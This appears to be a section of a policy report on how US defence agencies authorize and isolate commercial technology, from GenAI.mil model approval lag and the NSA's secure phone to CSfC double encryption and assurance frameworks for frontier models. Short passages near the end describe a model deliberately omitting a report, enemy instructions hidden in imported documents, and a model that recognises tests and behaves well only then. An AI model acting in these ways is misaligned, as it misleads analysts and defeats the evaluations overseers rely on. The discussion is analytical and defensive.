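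There is no comparable public record of ATOs, because each one is an internal decision. The usual description is Mitchell's, that one often takes months. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to newer AI suppliers, the military had cut the time for bringing them onto secret and top secret networks from 18 months or longer to less than three months. Their account gives no dates for any particular product, and it covers the entire process of joining a network, of which the ATO is only one part.

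### Approving the process instead of each version

An ordinary ATO covers a system as the assessors found it, while a continuous authorization covers the way a team builds and runs its software. The official examines the team's tools, tests and monitoring, and agrees in advance which changes the team may make without asking again. To qualify under a Pentagon memorandum of February 2022, a team must monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software by an approved method.

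When a programmer on such a team changes the code, automated tools scan the new version for known weaknesses, run the team's tests, and check the settings against the agreed ones. The tools block the release if anything fails. Otherwise, the update goes into use the same day and the team keeps the results as evidence. The official watches the monitoring data and can withdraw the authorization.

This removes most of the wait for updates, although the team still has to earn the first approval. It also changes the basis for the official's trust, because the official knows less about any one version than a full review would have shown but more about the system's current state. For most software this is probably a worthwhile trade-off, since a year-old review of code that has since changed is also poor evidence.

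These checks suit frontier models less well because the tools can check the web page, log-in system and connections around a model, but cannot scan the trained model for faults in the same way. If a developer replaced the model and changed nothing else, the checks would pass even if the new model gave worse advice.

There is little direct evidence that continuous authorization shortens the wait, but the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers an indirect comparison. Google's Gemini became the portal's first product in December 2025. Four months later, Google was able to add a newer model, about eight weeks after commercial customers got it. OpenAI, which had no approved service on the portal, needed almost seven months from announcement to launch. Whatever the formal basis of Google's approval, updating an approved service was much faster than getting one approved.

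The agents on the portal are a more extreme case. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that staff had built more than 100,000 of them by late April 2026, and that the agents had authorizations to operate at IL5. Nobody can have reviewed that many agents individually in under five months, so the approval must rest on the platform and the tool that staff use to make them. This is the same idea as approving a team's process, except that most of these builders are not programmers.

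The suppliers' figure of three months, down from 18, is weaker evidence. Reuters dates the improvement to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, when officials suddenly needed replacements, so urgency may explain more of it than any change in procedure.

### The arithmetic of the lag

Suppose a model version enters approved use E months after its public release, and the next approved version replaces it R months later. It is E months old when it enters service and E + R months old when it leaves, so its average age in service is E + R/2 months.

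This assumes that reviewers start on each version as soon as it is released and can work on several at once. If they review one at a time and the supplier releases versions faster than they can review them, the lag is longer. Each review then starts with a version that is already R/2 months old on average and takes E months, and the approved version stays in service for the E months of the next review. The average age of the version in service is then 3E/2 + R/2. With a seven-month review and a new release every three months, that is 12 months, compared with 8.5 months if the reviews overlap.

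If capability doubles every d months, a version that is A months old is behind a model released today by a factor of 2 to the power A/d. Estimates of d usually rely on task length. METR, a research group that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the length of task that a given model can complete half the time. In March 2025, METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, it put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

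The table covers a slow case, in which review takes seven months and the institution upgrades once a year, and a fast case, in which review takes one month and upgrades come every three months. An ordinary customer's model is not brand new either, so the table also compares each case with a customer who takes every new version from a supplier that releases one every three months. That customer's version is 1.5 months old on average.

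| Case | Compared with | Months behind | Gap if d = 7 | Gap if d = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (E = 7, R = 12) | A model released today | 13 | 3.6 times | 8.1 times |
| Slow (E = 7, R = 12) | An ordinary customer's model | 11.5 | 3.1 times | 6.4 times |
| Fast (E = 1, R = 3) | A model released today | 2.5 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Fast (E = 1, R = 3) | An ordinary customer's model | 1 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

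The doubling time matters in the slow case but makes little difference in the fast one. The upgrade cycle matters nearly as much as the review. In the slow case, six of the 13 months come from upgrading only once a year. An institution could remove most of those six months by upgrading more often, without speeding up its reviews, provided it had enough reviewers for the extra versions.

An eightfold gap means that if the newest model succeeds in half its attempts at eight-hour software tasks, the approved one succeeds in half its attempts at one-hour tasks. It does not mean that staff with the approved model get an eighth as much work done, because many of their requests are short, such as summarising a policy or drafting a form, and the newer model adds little on tasks that both complete reliably. Nextgov reported two examples of time saved, both supplied by the Pentagon's data chief. A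 lab director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time to draft statements of work from weeks to hours, and a user at Navy Recruiting Command built a database in three months instead of several years. Both used a portal whose models were weeks or months behind the public ones.

The gap matters more when a model has to work alone for a long time, for example as an agent or when searching software for weaknesses. METR's measure also has limits, because a 50 percent success rate is too low for most official work and tidy test problems are easier than tasks that depend on knowing the office. Restrictions on a system can also limit its usefulness more than its age does. The official with the personal Claude subscription described a twelvefold difference in speed and blamed missing connections to email and other software.

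### Frontier models, from release to approved use

| Product | Version | Public release | Approved or in use | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Running in May 2024, accreditation pending | Top secret |
| Claude, through Palantir | Claude 3 and 3.5 at first | March and June 2024 | November 2024 | Secret (IL6) |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Not in the announcement | Unknown | 9 December 2025 | IL5 |
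| Gemini for Government, updated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Late April 2026 | IL5 |
| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | Not in the announcement | Unknown | 31 August 2026 | IL5 |
| Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | Not in the announcement | Unknown | 31 August 2026 | IL5 |
| ChatGPT and Grok in the Maven system | Not public | Unknown | By September 2026 | Classified |

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, 14 months after the model's public release. The model was already answering questions there, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it. The delay for Claude was shorter. Anthropic and Palantir, a software company that supplies the military, announced in November 2024 that agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 through Palantir's secret-level cloud, some five to eight months after the models came out. In February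 2026 Claude was still the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

The lag is unknown for most products on GenAI.mil because the Pentagon and its suppliers announce them as "Gemini", "ChatGPT" or "Grok", names that each cover a series of models. Google Cloud (2025) announced the portal's first product without giving a model version. Google had released Gemini 3 to the public on 18 November (Jain, 2026). If the portal opened with that model, staff were three weeks behind the public, but if it opened with an older one, the lag was longer.

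The April 2026 update contains the only models for which both the public release date and the date of arrival on GenAI.mil are known. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, told Nextgov that GenAI.mil users were getting Gemini 3.1 Pro "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", though some had already been using a preview for several weeks. That was nearly twice the 30-day target the Pentagon had set in January 2026 for putting models into use after public release. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that the update also included a smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Google had released it in December, about four months earlier.

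ChatGPT Mil's lag behind the public product is harder to estimate. When OpenAI announced it on 9 February 2026, the public ChatGPT ran GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records an update to that model the next day. By 9 September, nine days after ChatGPT Mil went live, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to the public. If the military product launched with the model that was current when work on it began, it was several versions old on its first day. If OpenAI swapped in newer models before launch, it may have been close to current. The Department of War gave only the product's name, its IL5 accreditation and a list of features. It also said that more features would come later, so even a current model might do less in ChatGPT Mil than in the commercial product.

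OpenAI's releases to other federal users are better documented. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* presented GPT-5.4 as the company's most capable model for professional work. The model reached federal users on Amazon's government cloud in June, according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, but GPT-5.5 was already out by then. By 26 October, GPT-6.1 Terra was rolling out, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes*. If a supplier releases new versions this often, a reviewer who met a 30-day target every time would nearly always have a review in progress.

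The NSA seems to have had no lag. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions reports that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, before its public release and despite the administration's ban on the company.

### Testing, building and contracting

The timelines of ChatGPT Mil and Grok include work other than the security testing that gets blamed for delays of this kind. The Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025 and similar ones with xAI, Google and Anthropic within weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*. OpenAI's contract was for a pilot programme on how frontier AI could change the department's operations, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the portal version as the next phase.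 About eight months passed between the contract and the start of public work on ChatGPT Mil. The pilot took up some of that time, and the rest may have gone on negotiation or waiting for the portal, which did not open until December.

Work on a version for sensitive unclassified data began in February. In June, an OpenAI official expected it to go live in "early July", but it did not arrive until 31 August, 203 days after the announcement.

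Grok's launch slipped further. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* announced an agreement in December 2025 and a target of early 2026 for first deployment. In January, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise that Grok would "go live later this month". The department launched it on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT Mil. That was more than a year after the contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026).

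Breaking Defense had reported in February that Grok joined the portal on 22 December. It probably misread the December agreement, because Tucker still found no announced deployment when ChatGPT Mil went live. The two products started about seven weeks apart and finished on the same day, which suggests that something on the government's side held them up. The timing would also fit a decision to hold one back for a joint launch.

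Tucker's account of those months comes from a former defence official who had taken part in such tests and called the process "arduous". Much of the work the official described was building an environment for the model, which means finding computing power, keeping track of users and their different security conditions, compiling the data the model will draw on, and anticipating what people will ask for. DISA builds this environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The two jobs run side by side, so a fault the NSA finds can send DISA back to rebuild, and an outsider cannot divide the seven months neatly between them.

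Grok and the newer versions of ChatGPT probably reached Maven, the military's classified, Palantir-based data and targeting system, before they reached GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. If testing set the pace, they should have reached Maven later, because classified networks have stricter security requirements. When the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies in May 2026, it did not say when the models would be available, some contracts were unfinished, and DefenseScoop (2026) could not establish which companies already had full authorization. But on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the work in Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". Vincent reports that he also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster.

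Maven already had an approved environment, with users, permissions and data in place. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining people takes much longer. Officials also had a deadline for removing Claude, so haste may account for part of the difference. Still, the order in which the models arrived is hard to explain if security testing was the main cause of delay on GenAI.mil.

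Contract terms can block a product altogether. Claude had been running on classified networks for more than a year, and officials had said it would join GenAI.mil. The dispute over its terms of use kept it out, and faster testing would not have changed that.

The three causes also recur at different rates. An institution negotiates with each supplier once, or again when the terms change. It builds the environment once and then maintains it. Testing must be repeated for every new version, so it decides whether an institution can keep to 30 days after the first launch. Dahut credits Google's eight weeks to its choice of environment. Google uses software to separate government customers from others on its commercial cloud, while some competitors use physically separate data centres, and she says this lets Google accredit new products faster. She was selling the service, however, and the eight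 weeks is a single result. By contrast, engineers built a separate environment for the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT because the department does not allow sensitive data on the commercial model.

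## Government-only products and commercial products kept in isolation

When an agency cannot accept a commercial product as sold, it has two approved alternatives. It can pay for a trusted product built only for government, or it can buy the commercial product and isolate it with controls that prevent data leaks and outside access. The Pentagon's separate version of ChatGPT is an example of isolation. The NSA has tried both approaches with mobile phones, turning to isolation after disappointing results with its own smartphone.

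### The NSA's own smartphone

In the mid-2000s a senior official might carry an ordinary mobile phone, a handheld for email and a separate secure phone. In June 2005 the NSA hired two defence contractors, General Dynamics and L-3 Communications, to replace all three with one device that would handle calls up to top secret, and email and browsing on government networks up to secret. *Handheld Gadget Ensures Safe Sharing*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, describes how the contractors designed custom hardware as the secure foundation, then added commercial components and Windows software. On the General Dynamics phone, one button switched off every radio so that the owner could carry it into a secure room.

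The NSA planned for 24 months of development but certified the General Dynamics phone, the Sectéra Edge, after 30 months, in December 2007. Route Fifty's *NSA okays Sect'ra Edge smart phone* (2008) gives the price as $3,350 and the start of deliveries as March 2008. Apple had released the first iPhone nine months earlier, at $499 or $599 with a two-year contract. Gizmodo's *Video of the Only National Security Agency-Approved Smartphone, the $3,350 Sectera Edge* called the Sectéra Edge a brick with the styling of a five-year-old Palm Treo.

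Troy Lange, who later ran the NSA's mobile programme, largely agreed. In AFCEA's *Hooked on Mobile Security*, he says the specification had more than 800 requirements, and that the result was large, unrewarding to use and "a little bit behind the times". Few customers used it.

The main obstacle was probably low demand rather than price. According to AFCEA's *Secure Handhelds Clear Device Clutter*, secure communications equipment for one official's home cost about $60,000, so the phone was a bargain for anyone who needed that, but few people did. The NSA expected the Defense Department to issue about 8,000 of the phones in two years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics wins NSA contract* (2007) reports a ceiling of $300 million over five years, enough for nearly 90,000 phones at the list price. The Air Force was still buying them in June 2011, but Route Fifty's *Air Force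 brass to get secure smart phones* (2011) puts the order at 300, for senior leaders.

The phone also became outdated. The developers planned to add functions through software updates, but the NSA had to certify those too. Dark Reading (2009) reported that the agency certified release 2.0 in June 2009. Apple began selling its third iPhone that month. General Dynamics has since discontinued the Sectéra Edge.

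### Radiation-hardened processors

Satellite builders face a similar choice, but their concern is reliability rather than secrecy. In orbit, charged particles can flip a bit in a processor's memory, and radiation gradually damages the chip itself. Manufacturers therefore make radiation-hardened processors, using special materials or circuit layouts that resist these effects, and a small group of customers pays for these versions of commercial products.

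The best-known example is BAE Systems' RAD750, a radiation-hardened version of IBM's PowerPC 750 that went on sale in 2001. In *Comparative Analysis of Present and Future Space-Grade Processors with Device Metrics*, Lovelly and George (2017) compared it and a newer BAE chip, the RAD5545, with the commercial processors they were based on. They used the manufacturers' documents to calculate the maximum number of operations each chip could perform, so real programs would run slower on all of them.

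| Processor | Clock speed | 32-bit integer operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| RAD750 (hardened) | 133 MHz | 0.27 billion |
| PowerPC 750, its commercial original | 400 MHz | 0.80 billion |
| RAD5545 (hardened) | 466 MHz | 3.73 billion |
| QorIQ P5040, its commercial original | 2,200 MHz | 17.60 billion |
| Samsung Exynos 5433, a phone processor | – | 147.20 billion |

When the RAD750 went on sale, Intel was selling desktop processors that ran at up to 2,000 MHz, although clock speed is only a rough guide to performance when designs differ. The RAD5545 can do about a fortieth as much work as the Samsung phone chip and uses five times the power.

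Hardening explains only part of that fortyfold gap. It made the RAD5545 about five times slower than its commercial original, which was already about eight times slower than the phone chip. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Microprocessor hardened to survive in space* says that developers of space chips start from mature commercial designs to save on research, so a processor is already behind newer commercial chips before it is hardened.

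The performance penalty varies with the type of chip. Xilinx's hardened Virtex-5QV has circuits that customers configure for a particular job. It keeps two-thirds of the 32-bit integer performance of the commercial chip it is based on, and can do 16 times as much as the RAD5545. It is better suited to repetitive calculations such as image processing than to general software.

*Survey of Processors for Space* (Ginosar, 2012) puts the price of a RAD750 at more than $200,000. Ginosar worked for a company that sells a rival space processor, but the figure matches the per-board price that BAE's programme manager quoted for the previous model. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems moves into third generation rad-hard processors* reported that customers had ordered RAD750s for 40 computers on 18 spacecraft and would wait 10 to 12 months for delivery. BAE Systems was still advertising the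 chip as "the best space microprocessor available today by any selection criterion" in *RAD750 Radiation-hardened PowerPC microprocessor* (2025).

### Why the cost stays high and the product falls behind

The cost of each unit is roughly F/N + c, where F is the fixed cost of designing, testing and certifying the product, N is the number sold, and c is the cost of making one more. Suppose a secure phone costs $30 million to develop and certify. If the maker sells 8,000, that adds $3,750 to the cost of each phone. If it sells 10 million, that adds $3. Making the phone more efficiently lowers only c, but the main problem is F/N. For hardened chips, F can be very large because a modern chip factory costs more than $1 billion, and, as Ginosar points out, producers spread that cost over a very small market.

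Low sales also delay the next version. A consumer phone maker pays for next year's model out of this year's sales. At the list price, 8,000 secure phones would have brought in about $27 million, and that had to cover manufacturing too. A successor therefore needed another government budget, specification and certification, while consumer phones improved every year. Digital cancelled its secure operating system because the same market was too small. Lange reached the same conclusion about phones: "The government by itself is not large enough to drive that kind of investment."

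Some customers still need the special product. A US Air Force satellite launched in 1999 carried a hardened processor and a commercial one that ran the same instructions 20 times faster. The commercial system's software executed everything twice to catch errors, but Ginosar reports that operators still had to reboot it every 2 to 12 days on average, while the hardened one rarely crashed. Such interruptions may be tolerable in a camera, but not in the computer that steers the satellite. The NSA likewise keeps government-built encryption for needs that commercial products cannot meet, according to its *Commercial Solutions for Classified* (2017).

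Satellite engineers also use fast commercial chips more safely by running three copies of a processor in parallel and adding a circuit that takes the majority answer, so an error that radiation causes in one copy doesn't change the result. This works because a particle that hits one chip normally doesn't affect the others. It would not help with a design fault, since all three chips would have the same one. The NSA's approach to commercial encryption similarly depends on its components being unlikely to fail together.

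### Two layers of commercial encryption

In 2012 the NSA gave government staff about 100 Android phones under a pilot called Fishbowl, so named because users could talk only to one another. Each phone encrypted its calls twice, with separate commercial methods. A failure would therefore need "two independent bad things to happen", NSA official Margaret Salter said in iTnews' *NSA builds Android phone for top secret calls*. According to Lange, officials had previously verified a product by checking every line of its code, which took a long time. With two layers, they could accept less certainty about each.

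The programme that applies this idea is Commercial Solutions for Classified. The NSA says that customers can put its designs into use "in months, not years", and its policy makes the programme the first option to consider. A project goes through these steps:

1. The NSA publishes a design, called a capability package, for a particular job. There are packages for mobile access, wireless networks on a site, links between sites, and stored data.
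2. The customer chooses components from an approved list. An accredited laboratory has tested each one under the Common Criteria, and the maker has agreed to fix vulnerabilities promptly.
3. The customer, or a contractor it hires, builds the system and registers it with the NSA.
4. The customer's own authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk of connecting it.

A laptop might connect to a secret network over a public mobile network. One program on the laptop encrypts the data, and a second program encrypts the result. At the agency's end, one machine removes the outer layer and another removes the inner one. Someone who intercepts the traffic and breaks the outer layer finds only more encrypted data.

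The benefit can be put as a formula. Let A be the event that an attacker can break the outer layer, and B the event that the same attacker can break the inner one. The chance that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If A and B are unrelated, A happening does not change the chance of B, so the probability of both is P(A) × P(B). Two layers that each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing that year.

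Now suppose both products contain the same encryption code, and there is a 0.2 percent chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it. Each product also has a 0.8 percent chance of failing through a flaw of its own. Each product still has about a 1 percent chance of failing, so testing either one alone would show no difference. But the chance that both fail is now 0.002 + (0.998 × 0.008 × 0.008), or about 1 in 480. That is about 20 times higher than if the failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared code, so removing every other flaw would hardly reduce it.

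The NSA knows that layers with the same source code have the same vulnerabilities, and Lange says so himself. The programme originally required customers to buy the two layers from different manufacturers. According to the NSA's *CSfC Components List*, one manufacturer may now supply both if it documents how the two products differ in their code, encryption libraries, hardware and development teams. The NSA has accepted such documentation from Samsung for two kinds of encryption on its phones.

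The NSA accepts different manufacturers as sufficient proof that the two layers are independent, even though two companies can build on the same open-source library. Only a company that supplies both layers must explain how their code differs, and that explanation is better evidence of independence than the manufacturer's name.

Both layers can fail for the same reason even when their code differs. Both encrypt on the same laptop, so malicious software there can read a document before either layer encrypts it. Both use algorithms from one government-approved set, so a mathematical breakthrough could weaken them together. The NSA acknowledges that the design for stored data, two layers of disk encryption, keeps a thief from reading a lost laptop but does not show whether someone tampered with it before its owner got it back. Each organisation must therefore decide when a device counts as lost.

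The scheme has considerably narrowed the gap with consumer phones. Samsung's Galaxy S24 completed its evaluation in May 2024, just over three months after it went on sale, whereas the government's own phone took years to develop and was outdated when it arrived. But a version of the list with entries up to September 2024 included no email programs, and its newest Google phone was the Pixel 7, although Google had since released the Pixel 8 and Pixel 9.

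### Commercial clouds inside classified networks

Agencies have also isolated whole data centres. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a contract worth up to $600 million to build a private version of its commercial cloud for the intelligence agencies. Other suppliers have since built clouds for secret and top secret data. An air gap provides most of the protection for these clouds, so the software inside can stay close to the commercial version.

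An isolated copy of a commercial cloud cannot stay identical to the original for long. A public cloud consists of hundreds of services, such as storage, databases and translation, and many of them depend on others. To offer one of them on a classified network, the supplier must install everything it depends on, replace any part that relies on the public internet, and have the result approved. Customers therefore start with only some of the services. Even at the unclassified level, approval covers only named products, as with Google's authorization for IL5.

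Commercial products are also harder to update when they are isolated. On a public cloud, engineers can release a change gradually, watch for errors from thousands of customers and reverse it within minutes. They can do none of this remotely across an air gap, and they may learn little about what went wrong, because error reports can contain classified data and cannot be sent back freely. Each service can fall behind its public version separately, and the supplier has fewer customers to share the cost of catching up. An isolated commercial product is still much cheaper than a government-only one, because commercial customers have already paid for the design.

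### Frontier models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon extended this arrangement to frontier AI through agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which had taken over xAI, the maker of Grok) and Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia. The companies agreed to put their technology on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense described their AI as now approved for those networks, which probably overstates it. The Pentagon said that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" there, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

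Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, grouped the eight companies into makers of proprietary models, suppliers of open-source models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Open models have a practical advantage on air-gapped networks because the Pentagon can hold a copy and keep running it even if the supplier withdraws, although it then has to find its own improvements.

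The Pentagon also plans to extend GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, to secret and higher networks. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in its AI office, told Federal News Network (*DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*) that he wanted the models available to anyone with a department identity card, including civilians and contractors. That would give the suppliers far more users than the NSA's phone ever had. In its first five months, 1.3 million people used the unclassified portal.

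ChatGPT Mil is a separately engineered version of ChatGPT. According to Tucker, it keeps the familiar commercial interface but has extra security functions and must be run and maintained as a separate service. Unlike the NSA with its phone, the Pentagon did not have to pay to invent the underlying technology.

Some suppliers go further and change the model. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that it said refused less often when working with classified material. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, had released Defense Llama in November 2024, a version of Meta's open Llama model fine-tuned on military doctrine and the laws of war. Fine-tuning trains a finished model on many selected examples so that it responds in similar ways, and costs far less than training a model from the beginning.

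Fine-tuning brings back some of the drawbacks of a government-only product. The tuned model behaves differently from the public one, so test results and complaints from millions of commercial users no longer fully apply to it. When the supplier releases a better base model, somebody has to repeat the tuning and the tests before the military can benefit. If the tuning examples include secret documents, the model may reproduce parts of them, so its owner has to treat the model as secret and cannot use it on a less protected network.

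### What isolation costs

Isolation makes a product less useful partly by limiting its connections. Fishbowl sent all of a phone's traffic through the agency. "If I want pizza, I have to go through the enterprise", Salter said. At first the phones also worked only inside the continental United States. A language model on an air-gapped network cannot look up current web pages, so staff have to bring in any outside information it needs. They also have to connect it to the agency's own files, after someone has collected the files and sorted them by who may see them.

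The model also needs a great deal of computing power, and isolation makes that more expensive. A public service can share its chips among customers in many time zones, whose demand peaks at different hours. An isolated copy needs enough chips for its own busiest hour, and nobody outside can use them when they are idle. A department that wants the same model at IL5, IL6 and IL7 may need three separate sets of chips. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat, partly because of its computing and connectivity needs. A combat unit may have neither a reliable link to a data centre nor room for one of its own.

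Air-gapped systems lag furthest behind the latest models because each new version has to be brought in from outside. Copying a model's files takes little time compared with testing the model in its new environment.

### What isolation protects, and what it leaves alone

Despite these drawbacks, isolation protects well against secrets getting out, whether through a careless user, a leak at the supplier or a model that copies data to the wrong place. It also makes it much harder for outsiders to reach the model and the files connected to it. Finally, it limits what a misbehaving model can do, since an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot attack anything there.

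Isolation does not change how reliable the model is. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of 200 intelligence reports, and the model leaves out the one that contradicts the rest. Every security control has worked, since no data has left the network and no intruder has entered, but the analyst still has a misleading summary. A model pursuing an aim its users did not intend could leave out the report deliberately, and an air gap would not reveal it.

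Outsiders can also influence a model without connecting to it. Intelligence agencies constantly import foreign documents, and an enemy can hide instructions in one, hoping that a model will follow them. The document will get across the air gap because it looks like ordinary text to the people and programs that inspect imports. Isolation still limits the harm, since the model cannot send anything back to the enemy. But the model may distort a summary, and if it is an agent with permission to change files, it can do damage on the network that holds the most sensitive ones.

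Automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to machines, is a further risk. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, welcomed the May agreements as "long overdue" but told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon must also train its staff against this bias. Isolation may make it worse, because staff who see a model on a top secret network know that it has passed strict checks and may assume that somebody has also checked its judgement.

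Kahn sees an advantage in having several suppliers, because users can put the same question to different models and learn that they do not all work alike. Different answers are a useful warning. Agreement is harder to interpret, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and two models can therefore make the same mistake. Similarly, two encryption products with shared code give less protection than they seem to. An analyst who takes agreement as confirmation assumes that the models' errors are independent, but the network the models run on does not make them so.

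## What testing can establish about a frontier model

To certify a frontier model, an evaluator would have to state how often a specific version fails at a given task under given conditions. The approval for models on GenAI.mil is based on security work by DISA and the NSA. It allows staff to enter sensitive unclassified data, but it does not show how often the models' answers are wrong.

Staff fill that gap with their own impressions. A defence official told Tucker that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work, and that people should have both so they can use whichever they prefer for a task. That may be good advice, but it wasn't based on any measurements.

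A certificate also needs a defined task. NATO's 2021 AI principles call for testing AI within "explicit, well-defined use cases". The UK Ministry of Defence's AI rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Testers must cover that domain, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely outside it. They can do this for a program that recognises ships, because they can list the sensors, distances and weather, but not for a chat portal that staff use for whatever comes up that day. A certificate for ChatGPT in general would therefore mean little, though one for ChatGPT summarising supply reports might mean something.

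### Why evaluators cannot analyse the whole model

The Orange Book required a reference monitor simple enough for people to analyse completely. Evaluators could attempt this analysis on a security kernel because a programmer had written each instruction for a reason. In the usual method, which the UK rules describe, engineers break a requirement for the whole system into requirements for the software, break those into detailed ones, and link each of these to code and tests. An evaluator can follow the links in both directions.

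The ministry says that with machine learning, the links often break at the detailed requirements. Suppose a command needs summaries that mention every fuel shortage. No part of the model corresponds to that requirement. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output as a whole, and each weight can affect many kinds of answer. A computer can read every weight in minutes, but that does not reveal whether the model will mention every shortage.

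To protect secrets, an agency can treat a model as evaluators treated the programs outside Schell's kernel, without examining how it works. But the agency bought the model for its judgement, so it still has to assess what the model produces.

Where these links are missing, the UK rules require developers to show instead that the training method and data together meet the intent of the requirement. Developers must also keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification. A contractor that builds a ship detector can supply this evidence. The developer of a frontier model trains it on a very large mixture of text, with no particular military requirement in mind, and seldom discloses the details. The ministry nevertheless demands as much confidence in AI that it buys as in AI that it builds, and warns that its own teams may have to set up extra assurance work when a supplier's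 evidence falls short.

### How much a clean test proves

Without a way to analyse the model, evaluators have to sample its behaviour, because they cannot test every possible input. If a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible messages of just 100 pieces.

Evaluators who see no failures in n independent tests of a task can say only, with 95 percent confidence, that the model's failure rate on that task is below about 3/n. A model that fails with probability p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which equals 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n.

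| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Possible failures in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Running three thousand tests is practical when a program can mark the answers, but it is a large project when an experienced analyst has to read each one. A new version of the model requires another round.

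The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect, so testers may have to leave out uncommon situations, which can matter most in military work.

A second assumption is that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of the tests as tests and never fails those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the failure rate there could be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Running more tests of the same kind helps only slowly, because the model would recognise nine in ten of those too.

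### The 2025 assurance framework

Kapusta and colleagues start from the system's purpose. Their framework requires a team to write down what it claims about a system, gather evidence for each claim, and keep checking after the system enters service. They designed it to build on the Pentagon's existing reviews, so teams can reuse a security report or safety analysis as evidence.

| Phase | What the team does | What it must produce |
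|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Describes the need and the system, identifies the AI components and how people interact with them, defines claims, and decides what evidence will support them | System documentation, assurance claims, and an assurance plan with roles, schedules and rules for later monitoring |
| Establish | Plans and runs assessments, analyses the results, makes improvements, checks that they worked, and submits the argument for review and acceptance | Assurance cases, an approved plan, and a system that its stakeholders have accepted |
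| Maintain | Monitors the system, collects users' reports, controls versions, investigates incidents, and reassesses at intervals and after major changes | Monitoring records, reassessments, and an updated plan |

The top-level claim for every system is that it meets the framework's definition of assurance, and the team breaks this into smaller claims. The logistics command that wanted summaries of supply reports might claim that the summaries leave out no shortage above a certain size, that users can trace each figure to its source, and that text hidden in a report cannot change the summary. It could test the first claim on old reports in which staff had already marked every shortage. It would need a trial with users to test the second, and people who try to mislead the model to test the third.

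The second phase is iterative. If the model misses shortages that appear only in tables, the team might convert the tables to text, test again, and add both results to the assurance case. The reviewers the team named in its plan then accept the case or send it back. Kapusta and colleagues expect teams to move back and forth between the phases, and a finding made after the model enters service can reopen work from either earlier phase.

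An assurance case suits a frontier model better than a single certificate does. When a supplier replaces the model, the command can keep its claims, marked reports and acceptance rules, and rerun the tests. The first case is expensive, but later ones should cost less. Kapusta and colleagues expect the gain in speed to come mainly from clear and consistent requirements, since separate offices now make developers repeat tests and write slightly different reports on the same facts.

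They also use established language where they can, taking their definitions of hazard, mishap and risk from a military safety standard with small changes to the first two. Risk combines how bad a mishap would be with how likely it is. Using these definitions partly addresses the complaint that AI safety vocabulary weakens military standards.

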